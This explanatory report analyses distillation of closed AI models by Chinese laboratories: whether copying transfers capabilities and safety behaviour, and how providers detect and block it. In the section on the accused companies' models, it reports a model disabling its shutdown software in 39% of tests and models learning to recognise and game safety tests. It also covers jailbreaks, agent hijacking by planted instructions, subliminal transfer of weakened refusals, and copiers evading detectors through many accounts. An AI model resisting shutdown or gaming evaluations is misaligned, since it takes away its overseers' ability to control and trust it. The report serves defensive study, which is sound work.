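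Beating the original doesn't settle the matter either. The White House memo of April 2026 also said that models made by unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, an earlier Zhipu model. If a copy beats every model it learned from, at least some of its ability probably came from elsewhere, such as its own practice. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert suggests that GLM-5.3 is narrower than its American rivals, which would make it easier for Zhipu to focus its training on a few valuable skills.

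GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are close to a natural experiment because they share a base model, so a larger or better pre-trained model can't explain the difference between them. Zhipu must have produced that difference in about two months of further training. But in that time Zhipu expanded its reinforcement learning and, if Anthropic is right, also collected solutions from American models. GLM-5.2 may also have been trained on copied material, since the US agencies date the Chinese laboratories' campaigns to late 2024.

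Separating the two causes would require training the same starting model with and without the copied data, using equal computing power. The results below are invented.

| Further training | Attack scenarios passed |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning and copied solutions | 26% |

Comparing the last row with the first would attribute 21 points to copying, which added only six. Another version could replace the copied solutions with the same number from an open-weight model whose licence allows it. If that version also reached 26%, Zhipu could have made the same gain legitimately, without the American models. The tests would need enough attempts to measure a success rate, and they would need private, newly written code so that the model couldn't answer from memory.

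Only Zhipu could run this experiment with its real training data, but others could approximate it. GLM-5.2's weights are public, so an American company could train that model on measured amounts of its own model's permitted outputs. Anthropic says it has researched distillation. If it published the size of the gains and compared them with those from reinforcement learning alone, outsiders could start to judge how much a campaign like Zhipu's helped.

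## Whether refusals and other safety behaviour pass to the copy

Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lose the original models' safeguards. A copier who trains on a model's answers certainly won't get its filters or account monitoring, because providers run these on their own servers, outside the model. When a filter blocks an answer, the copier only loses one training example.

The original model's refusals are outputs like any others, so a copy can learn them if they are in its training data. Researchers have also found that a model can pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to them, which raises the question of whether a copy could inherit caution, or a lack of it, from harmless logs.

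### Refusals in the training data

A log of coding jobs contains few requests that the original agent refused, so a copy trained on it learns little about refusing. Copiers are also likely to throw out the refusals they do collect, since developers usually discard failed runs and a refused task counts as a failure. The copy's refusals will therefore come mostly from its starting model, if training doesn't remove them.

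Refusals and other safety behaviour may not survive copying, even when the training data is harmless. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions and answers made both models comply with more harmful requests. The size of this effect seems to depend on whose answers the model learns from. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, trained two chat models on the models' own answers to at most 1,000 harmless prompts. The number of unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests rose from one to two for Llama-2-7B and from four to six for Qwen2.5-7B. Training a model on its own answers presumably changes its weights only a little, and less than training it on another company's answers would.

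Training on a safer model's answers doesn't reliably help either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make three small models safer by training them on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, worked on o1-mini 3.1% of the time. Training raised their success rate from 5.7% to 8.3% on Qwen3-8B and from 12.5% to 13.9% on Llama-3-8B. The third model, Gemma-2-2B, did worst. The small models became slightly safer in a few languages but less safe overall.

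Other kinds of safety behaviour can be weaker or stronger in the copy. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning model with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models gave toxic answers slightly more often (20.3% against 17.7%) and stereotyped answers about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%). But in tests of one attack, they leaked private information much less often (49.7% against 96.5%).

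Refusals may be hard to copy partly because they appear only in response to certain requests. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested an artificial case, with original models that refused almost every request containing a hidden trigger. Copies trained on the originals' text, which is mostly what customers of closed models get, learned little of this behaviour, while copies trained on the originals' token probabilities could learn substantially more.

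### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the rest. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it often named the owl. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B.

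The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student trains. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with cats and 25,800 number sequences. A student that could change all its weights freely named the cat 3% of the time. Another student used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits the change to each weight matrix to a few directions, here just one. It named the cat 87% of the time. The 2026 paper on LoRA concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of this technique, but Feng and colleagues also produced it without LoRA, with far more data.

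They also found that penalties meant to keep a student close to its starting weights made the effect stronger. Kopiczko and colleagues' drift penalty acted on the copy's predictions, not its weights, so it may work differently. Still, copiers can't assume that a drift penalty keeps hidden traits out.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. If the student starts from the same weights as the original, then under suitable conditions training on the original's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the original (as summarised in Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*).

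A simplified version shows why the outputs needn't concern owls. Suppose that a small training step towards liking owls shifts the original's weights by $\Delta$. Its output on some number prompt then changes by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ lists how sensitive that output is to each weight. A student trained to match the new output moves its own weights in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between the two movements is

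$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta = |J\Delta|^2 \ge 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the original's step, whatever the prompt is about. For example, if a model has two weights, with $\Delta = (1, 2)$ and $J = (3, -1)$, the original's output changes by 3 − 2 = 1, so the student moves in the direction (3, −1). Its second weight moves the opposite way to the original's, but the overlap between the two steps is still 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1, so the student's preference for owls increases slightly.

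This guarantees only the direction of a very small step, and the effect may be too small to notice. It also requires both models to have the same starting weights. If those differ, each model's output for the same prompt depends on its weights in a different way, and the overlap can be zero or negative.

### Weakened refusals in harmless answers

König and colleagues tested whether a loss of refusals can spread in this way. They found a direction in each model's activations that corresponds to refusing, and pushed the activations away from it while the model answered harmless prompts. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on those answers. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model answered unsafely.

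| Strength of the push | Llama-2 original | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 original | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The strongest push raised the original Qwen model's rate of unsafe answers by 88 percentage points. Its student's rate was 54 points higher than the control student's, so about 61% of the increase passed to the student. The Llama student stayed safe until its original had lost nearly all its refusals. The strongest push also made 19% of the Llama original's outputs incoherent, so the result at a push of 0.20 is more reliable. König and colleagues didn't try pushing the activations in random directions, which would have shown how much of the damage came simply from disturbing the model.

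A skill can also spread through unrelated answers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B trained to count letters, which it did with 97.6% accuracy. A fresh copy of the same model trained on that version's answers to unrelated instructions became better at counting letters, but remained far less accurate than that version. A control trained on the ordinary model's answers scored 26.6%.

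### Starting from another company's model

When *Beyond Owls* repeated the letter-counting test with a student from a different model family, Nemotron, the student scored 9.5% and its control scored 9.3%. Cloud and colleagues had also failed to pass preferences between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the same for OLMo and Qwen in both directions. For example, Qwen named the cat in 2.0% of answers before training on numbers from an OLMo model that preferred cats, and in 1.2% afterwards.

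Tang and colleagues did find transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. They trained many students on number sequences, mostly using small models with 160 million parameters, and counted how many were then more likely to name the chosen animal than any control student was.

| Original and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
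| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. Transfer was more reliable when students learned from the original model's probabilities for every possible next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Copiers can't get this much information from a closed provider that returns only text or a few probabilities.

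However, ordinary text can pass on more of a model's traits than lists of numbers can. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, discussed by Feng and colleagues, the original models answered everyday instructions while favouring something, such as the United Kingdom. A filter and a language-model judge removed answers that showed the preference, yet it still passed to student models from other families. Later work found faint traces of the preference in the remaining answers, which people and language models could often identify. An agent's logs contain comments and explanations, so they are more like these answers than like lists of numbers.

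The Chinese laboratories accused of copying Claude and GPT generally build on their own base models, so hidden traits, good or bad, are unlikely to have much effect on the copies. A million coding logs from Claude probably won't make another company's model as cautious as Claude. The risk is greater for someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on data generated by an altered version of the same model, such as one with its refusals removed. König's results suggest that checking the data for harmful content wouldn't be enough to catch this.

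### How the accused companies' models respond

Government tests have found weak safeguards in several of these companies' models. In September 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for an American model. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely to be hijacked as those built on leading American models. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in an email, website or code repository that the agent will read. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

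CAISI's July 2026 tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had more mixed results. The model refused most of 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and none of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded. It resisted attacks that an automated system tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as closed American models. However, it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. It also refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits, which CAISI gave it without saying that the purpose was malicious.

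In a joint evaluation published the same month, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also tried to develop exploits and attack simulated networks, and that its safeguards didn't prevent these attempts. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak too.

The most recent of these tests was in October 2026, when the Chinese safety group Fangcun examined DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model did better than earlier V4 versions in tests of blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, this fell to 2%.

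The evaluators didn't compare models trained with and without copied data, so these results don't prove that copying removes safety behaviour. A developer that does little safety training will release a model with weak refusals whether or not it copied another model. GLM-5.2 also fits that theory poorly, since the US agencies accuse its maker of copying American models, yet it was more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI tested.

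CAISI's comparison with American models is also uneven. It tested the American models with their providers' outside filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 without any, as someone who had downloaded the weights would. The comparison fairly measures what users can do with each model, but not how well the models themselves have learned to refuse, which is what could pass to a copy.

Models may also behave better when they notice a test. Fangcun warned that V4.1 Flash often seemed to notice when it was being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. Later scores may therefore overstate how much safety has improved.

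A researcher could isolate the effect of copying by measuring one model's refusals before and after training it on another company's logs, then repeating the test with the same number of the model's own logs.

### Passing on refusals deliberately

Developers can design training specifically to teach a model to refuse. *SafeSteer* (2026) tested this with four starting models. The researchers steered a teacher model so strongly towards refusing that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, which made it a dependable source of refusals. They then trained student models on this teacher's guidance and report that the students learned its safety behaviour without learning to refuse harmless requests.

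The teacher doesn't have to be a stronger model. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the same model as teacher and student, but gives the teacher extra information that helps it recognise and refuse harmful requests. On one set of attacks in ten languages, the extra information reduced the success rate against the teacher from 21.7% to 5.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 22.0% to 0.3% for Llama-2-7B. The student is then trained to respond in the same way without that information.

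A copier could use a related method to repair a copy that had lost its refusals. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes training a damaged model with two teachers. The model learns from its original, safe version on harmful prompts and from its current version on ordinary tasks, so that it keeps its new skills. A copier who started from a well-behaved open-weight model would already have both teachers and wouldn't need to send the closed model any harmful requests.

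Whether a laboratory does any of this depends on what it wants the copy to refuse. Anthropic suspects that DeepSeek used Claude's answers to teach its own models to avoid censored topics. If so, DeepSeek could have collected Claude's refusals to help with hacking or weapons in much the same way.

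## Query limits, account bans and the detection of copying

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of 667 each. Kopiczko and colleagues' agent took about 36 turns per software repair, so 667 exchanges would cover about 19 repairs. A working programmer could need that many repairs within weeks, so a query limit that allowed for such use would hardly have slowed the copying.

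The campaigns in Anthropic's September report used their accounts at very different rates. The Zhipu figure below assumes that all the exchanges went through the 273 accounts Anthropic linked to that operation.

| Traffic | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 850 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
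| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, customers' requests passed to Claude | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

If Anthropic had capped every account at 200 exchanges a day, Moonshot and Xiaomi could have carried on as before. Alibaba would have needed 15,000 accounts on its busiest day, but one reseller was already running more than 20,000. The honest programmer would have hit the cap during the sixth repair of the day.

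Query limits slow a copier with few accounts more than one with many. At 200 exchanges a day, one account would take 11 years to collect as many answers as DeepSeek used to distil R1 (804,745), whereas 3,500 accounts would take just over a day. A limit therefore forces the copier to coordinate many accounts, which raises its costs and gives the provider something to detect. No practical limit prevents someone from copying a narrow procedure after observing one run.

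### Charging in computing time

A service can also increase the computing needed to copy its model. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes a service that makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read each prediction. The puzzles get harder as an account draws more information out of the model. Honest customers get unaltered predictions after a short delay.

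The service uses PATE, a technique from privacy research, to estimate how much information a user has extracted. Several models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on the answer. The answer reveals little about any one part of the data if the models agree, and more if they split. The paper reports that this estimate reliably picks out users who try to extract more information than expected.

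However, the estimate is kept separately for each account. Suppose that each puzzle takes one second for an account's first 1,000 queries, and that the time doubles with every further 1,000. A copier who sends 10,000 queries from one account then needs almost 12 days of computing, but one who splits them evenly among ten accounts needs less than three hours in total. Unless the provider can link the accounts, the puzzles mostly slow down copiers who don't split their queries.

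### Looking for unnatural queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for early copying attacks on image classifiers, many of which made new queries by altering earlier ones by a set amount. For each new picture, the detector measures the distance to the most similar earlier picture that the same customer sent and the classifier put in the same category. An ordinary customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve, but a copier's pile up at a few values because the altered pictures all lie at similar distances from the pictures they came from. After 100 queries, the detector starts testing how well the distances fit a bell curve, and it raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

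On a classifier of handwritten digits, the detector caught two such attacks after 120 and 130 queries, without any false alarms. On a classifier of road signs, the strictest setting that caught all the attacks also raised many false alarms when a simulated car sent a series of pictures of a sign it was approaching, because those pictures, like an attacker's queries, are unusually similar. Language-model agents would presumably cause false alarms for the same reason. Each of an agent's requests repeats the history so far and adds a little, so nearly all of an honest customer's requests are close to an earlier one.

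Juuti and colleagues also considered a copier who knows exactly how the detector works and adds dummy queries to restore the bell curve. One attack with 1,600 useful queries needed at least 14,274 dummies, and across all the attacks there were between three and ten dummies for each useful query. Making suitable dummies was also difficult. But the detector examines each customer separately, so a copier with enough accounts can avoid it without dummies.

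The later Knockoff Nets attack didn't need to evade PRADA, because it sends ordinary, unaltered photographs. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated this attack by, for example, sending pictures of clothing to a digit classifier. A person would have noticed at once that these weren't digits, but PRADA didn't detect the attack from the distances between them, and the paper concludes that PRADA is unsuitable for detecting this kind of copying.

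Queries meant to copy a language model can look even more ordinary. Anthropic gives the approximate wording of one prompt from the campaigns, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, and this one became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

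Ari Karchmer proved in 2023 that some models can be copied without being detected by any defence that analyses only the queries, runs in a reasonable time and lets ordinary customers query freely. If a model is equivalent to a decision tree of moderate size, a copier can generate queries that no such defence can distinguish from ordinary ones, and still learn the model from the answers. The copier keeps a secret from when it generated the queries and uses it to interpret the answers, much as a recipient uses a key to read a coded message. Like much of cryptography, the proof rests on an unproven assumption, in this case that it is very hard to solve certain equations when some of the given results are wrong.

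This isn't a practical attack on a language model, and large laboratories have simpler ways of sending natural queries. Moonshot passed Claude requests from its own customers, who had real work to do. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to it. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built the reseller to collect customers' exchanges with the models, because it offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax. If so, a detector may find nothing odd in the queries. But Karchmer's theorem doesn't apply to a provider that also considers who is paying, where requests come from and which accounts act together.

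### Banning whole networks

According to Anthropic's February post, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Resellers make links between accounts harder to see by mixing a laboratory's requests with those of unrelated customers. They also spread the traffic between Anthropic's own service and outside cloud platforms.

Banning accounts one at a time achieves little, because resellers replace them. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and ban them all at once. Even that may not be enough, because when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a ban on one reseller's accounts can interrupt several laboratories at the same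 time. Anthropic also asks some users, such as those who appear to be reselling Claude, to verify their identity, and bans those who don't.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. A Chinese news report by 许, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, adds that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. At Alibaba's peak rate, an account that lasts two hours yields about 70 exchanges, or two software repairs, so a copier would need about 14,000 such accounts to collect a million exchanges. If Anthropic could ban every account that fast, copying would become much more expensive.

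How much a 90 to 99% cut helps depends on how much the copier was collecting. Applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, it would leave 1.5 to 15 million, more than the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, although each of those examples was a complete solution and an exchange may be a single step. According to 许, the figure also refers specifically to Claude's written reasoning. Agents can learn a good deal from visible actions alone, so the benefit to copiers may have fallen less than the amount of reasoning they collected did.

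OpenAI published a statement, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, on 20 November. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, taking down whole networks at once, and that the rate has risen markedly since the summer. The stated aim is to reduce how much material copiers get and to make it slower and more expensive to obtain, which falls short of stopping them.

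The number of bans is a poor measure of success, because it rises both when the provider gets better at finding false accounts and when copiers open more of them. The number can also sound larger than it is. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million bans for all reasons in the second half of 2025, or about 56,000 a week, so tens of thousands of bans for distillation is roughly as many as Anthropic made in an average week. The share of collected data that copiers lose is more informative, but OpenAI's ban figures don't include it.

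### What a 0.1% error rate means

Anthropic also blocks individual requests. According to 许, its classifier for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning works in two stages and wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. In systems like this, a quick check usually screens every request and a more careful one re-examines the ones it flags. If the first check wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirmed 5% of those, together they would wrongly flag 0.1% of legitimate requests.

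At that rate, the classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. The share of blocks that are mistakes depends on how common copying is. For illustration only, the table assumes that the classifier catches 90% of copying requests.

| Copying requests per million legitimate ones | Copying requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
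| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

The same classifier could be wrong in most of its blocks or in very few, depending on what fraction of traffic comes from copiers. Anthropic hasn't said what that fraction is for its own traffic, and it can't know exactly because it doesn't catch every copier.

Bans need more evidence than a single flag. If false flags occur at random, an honest account that sends 667 requests has a 49% chance of receiving at least one, so a provider that banned accounts after one flag would ban about half of such customers. The chance of five or more is only about one in 1,600. Requiring several flags therefore makes it much less likely that an honest customer is banned, but a copier with many accounts can keep the count low on each.

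Even one wrong block may matter for an agent, because it can interrupt a long task. If each step had a 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 3.5% of 36-step tasks would include at least one wrong block.

The classifier's errors won't fall at random, because some honest work resembles copying. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives the example of a developer who uses a GPT model to generate the first batch of training data for a small model that converts PDFs to clean text. Such a developer may send many similar requests about one narrow task, which is also how Anthropic describes a distillation attack. Even if the average error rate is low, the classifier may flag customers like this repeatedly and most others never.

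Legitimate customers may also have to pay for requests that are blocked by mistake. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has again been charging for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. At that rate, up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests could be charged for but not answered. The charge is meant to deter repeated attempts, and accounts that keep trying also get tighter usage limits. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract its reasoning. Anthropic says that nearly all of them failed, but the laboratory then used the few that had worked in a larger attack. This kind of search costs less when failed attempts are free. Anthropic could refund the customers it wrongly blocks and still deter attackers, if it had a reliable way to identify those customers.

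Customers who are blocked at least know that something has gone wrong. Anthropic at first made Fable 5 give worse answers when it suspected distillation, without telling the customer. Researchers objected that this could corrupt their evaluations and legitimate development work. AI Brief's *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and now visibly sends suspected requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic defended the original design by saying that invisible safeguards were easier to target narrowly. That's plausible, since copiers can adapt to a safeguard they can see, but customers who are wrongly flagged can't complain if they don't know it has happened.

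Bans can also harm legitimate companies. Some copiers use access keys stolen from these companies, and a provider that shuts off a stolen key may interrupt the work of the company that owns it.

### Comparing notes between companies

All these figures cover only traffic on the provider's own platform. If a laboratory switches to another company's model, as Zhipu partly did, Anthropic's figures improve even though the copying continues. The figures also leave out copiers the provider never identified and transcripts bought from data vendors, as SenseTime's were.

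Providers can close some of these gaps by sharing what they know. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Frontier Model Forum on preventing such attacks. When a reseller spreads one job across three companies, each sees only part of the pattern. If one company has linked a payment method to copying, that information can help another find the rest of the pattern. A company can also warn a competitor, as Anthropic was in a position to do when Zhipu had Claude grade another model's answers.

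Sharing doesn't help much if some companies have little reason to act. Copiers are paying customers, so a company that doesn't block them keeps their fees but leaves its model easier to copy. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue by refusing copiers' traffic, which ran to trillions of tokens. Anthropic acknowledges that doing nothing is easier commercially, and has urged other developers, platforms and companies that host models to build similar defences.

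## Hiding or summarising the agent's reasoning

Query limits and bans reduce how many answers a copier collects. Providers can also limit what each answer reveals, and they guard reasoning traces most closely. Google first let Gemini users read these traces but quickly hid them, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects.

### What a summary leaves out

The Frontier Model Forum calls reasoning traces a prime target for copiers because they show how a model reaches its answer. According to OpenAI, a trace can also reveal information the model left out of its final answer. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) points out that a trace may also contain the operator's hidden instructions or private data.

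Most closed providers show users a summary of the model's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues estimated from token counts that GPT-5 mini reduces about 3,200 tokens of reasoning to about 690. In one example, the task was to find the number k that makes two vectors parallel. The summary listed the planned steps without any numbers and included a remark about making each step clear, but the answer below it contained the whole derivation, ending in k = −1/3.

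In a case like this, the copier still gets the solution but not the agent's search for it, including false starts, rejected alternatives and checks. In the library job, the log would show that the agent undid its first patch and wrote a wrapper. The reasoning trace might also show which other fixes it considered and why it rejected them.

### Copies trained on traces and on summaries

In October 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment that measured this loss. It trained a pretrained Claude model on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning, and the copy fixed 402 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified (80.4%). A copy trained on summaries instead fixed 359 (71.8%).

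Those two scores alone don't show how much of the benefit of reasoning the summaries removed. To work that out, we also need the score of the same model trained on Opus 4.8's actions with no reasoning. The first column below contains invented values for that score.

| Score from actions alone | Gain from full reasoning | Gain from summaries | Share of the benefit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.4 points | 31.8 points | 21% |
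| 60% | 20.4 points | 11.8 points | 42% |
| 70% | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 83% |

Summaries tell a copier almost nothing beyond what the actions show if the true score is near 70%, but they reveal most of what the provider is trying to hide if it is near 40%. Either way, a copy that repairs 71.8% of the issues is a capable agent.

OpenAI published a similar comparison in November. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company trained student models on coding and defensive security work. Students that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from high-level summaries, even after both had gone through a little reinforcement learning. A serious copier would also use reinforcement learning, and a longer period of it might still let the students trained on summaries catch up.

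Kopiczko and colleagues found the opposite: their small copies did at least as well when trained on summaries as on full reasoning. The starting models may explain the difference. Kopiczko's already had their own way of reasoning, which training on another model's long traces largely replaced. If Anthropic's model had received no training after pre-training, it had no such habits to lose and needed to learn some. The small copies may also have been too weak to learn from long traces, or may have had too few examples. The accused laboratories have strong reasoning models of their own, so neither experiment closely matches their situation. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in finding that traces are worth protecting.

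How much a summary protects depends on what it omits, and its length is only a rough guide to how much useful detail is missing. *Compress-Distill* (2026) describes a way to shorten traces to make training more efficient. The original model answers questions with known answers and retries the ones it gets wrong, and only traces that lead to correct answers go into the training set. A second model then shortens each trace, with instructions to keep the essential steps, the main insights and the final answer. If it cuts a trace from 6,000 characters to 1,500, the student model has a quarter as much text to learn from but, ideally, still gets all the important steps. A provider instead wants a summary that tells a customer roughly what happened but leaves out the steps a student needs.

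Hiding the trace also doesn't stop a copier from training on substitute reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used openly available models to generate such reasoning from GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries. A student trained on this text scored 77.6% on MATH-500, against 56.8% for one trained on the answers and summaries alone. On JEEBench, a set of harder science and mathematics problems, it scored 42.3% against 11.7%. Some of that gain probably came from the open models and not from GPT-5 mini. The benefit was less dependable for code. In a test with DeepSeek's R1 as the original, one of the two students gained nothing from the substitute reasoning on a coding benchmark.

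### Tying reasoning to its context

An agent's reasoning is hard to keep on the provider's servers. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's software has to send back the whole conversation at every step. Without the earlier reasoning, the agent in the library job might have to work out again why its first patch failed. Anthropic therefore sends customers Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks that they can't read, and their software stores the blocks and returns them with the next request.

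Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* explains how the company now prevents people from using the blocks outside their original context. Its developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, lists three checks.

| What Anthropic checks | When the model can use the reasoning | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The operator's instructions, the tools and all earlier messages are unchanged | The request fails or, if the developer has chosen this, continues without the reasoning |
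| Model | Anthropic allows this model to read the other model's reasoning | The request continues without the reasoning |
| Account | The same account, or a linked one, produced the reasoning | The request continues without the reasoning |

The check on models keeps a strong model's reasoning away from less capable models with weaker safeguards. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1. If a laboratory collects transcripts through an account that Anthropic later bans, the check on accounts makes the encrypted reasoning in them harder to use from another account. OpenAI has a similar check on conversations. O'Shei reports that if someone changes an earlier message, OpenAI's interface drops the reasoning that followed it.

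Anthropic introduced the conversation check in stages. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every account that uses Claude through the developer interface. On four other recent models, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse among new accounts.

### How much less copiers collect

*Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens copiers extract is "10 to 100 times lower" than before, which matches the 90 to 99% reduction it announced in October. The Zhipu exchanges that Anthropic counted might have held 8 to 19 billion tokens. If most of that was reasoning, a 90% cut would leave 0.8 to 1.9 billion tokens, and a 99% cut would leave 80 to 190 million. DeepSeek used about 4.3 billion tokens to distil R1 into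 smaller models, so even a 90% cut would leave a copier with less than half that amount, though still enough to teach a narrower skill.

Anthropic acknowledges that its new measures haven't yet been tested against a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get past them, so the reduction could shrink once a laboratory makes one.

In OpenAI's in-house tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded an average of 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports these averages, which do not come from real traffic.

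A patient attacker might need only one successful attempt. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 86% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI would probably ban the accounts long before then. But an attacker who finds a working method can reuse it, as the laboratory that sent Claude 12,000 different requests did. An average over known attacks is weak evidence of whether a determined attacker could find a new one. OpenAI's test does show that the newer model resists the attacks OpenAI already knows about, which the older model often didn't.

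### What honest customers lose

The conversation check interferes with some ordinary software. Many agents shorten their own history when it gets too long, add reminders to earlier messages or change the available tools partway through a job. After such changes, Claude can no longer use its earlier reasoning, and the request fails unless the developer has chosen to continue without it. Anthropic now offers ways to shorten a conversation and change tools without triggering the check, but developers have to rewrite their software to use them. Until they do, Claude may have to redo some of its thinking, which Anthropic warns can significantly increase the number of tokens it produces. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't need to change anything.

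Removing private data has also become more disruptive. If an agent reads a file containing a password at step 5 of a 36-step job, and the developer later deletes the password from the history, the developer must also delete all of Claude's reasoning after that point, and Claude has to continue without it. But the restrictions protect customers when a transcript leaks, because an outsider can't use it to expose the private information in Claude's reasoning. An unchanged history also takes less computation to process, since Anthropic can reuse more of its earlier computation.

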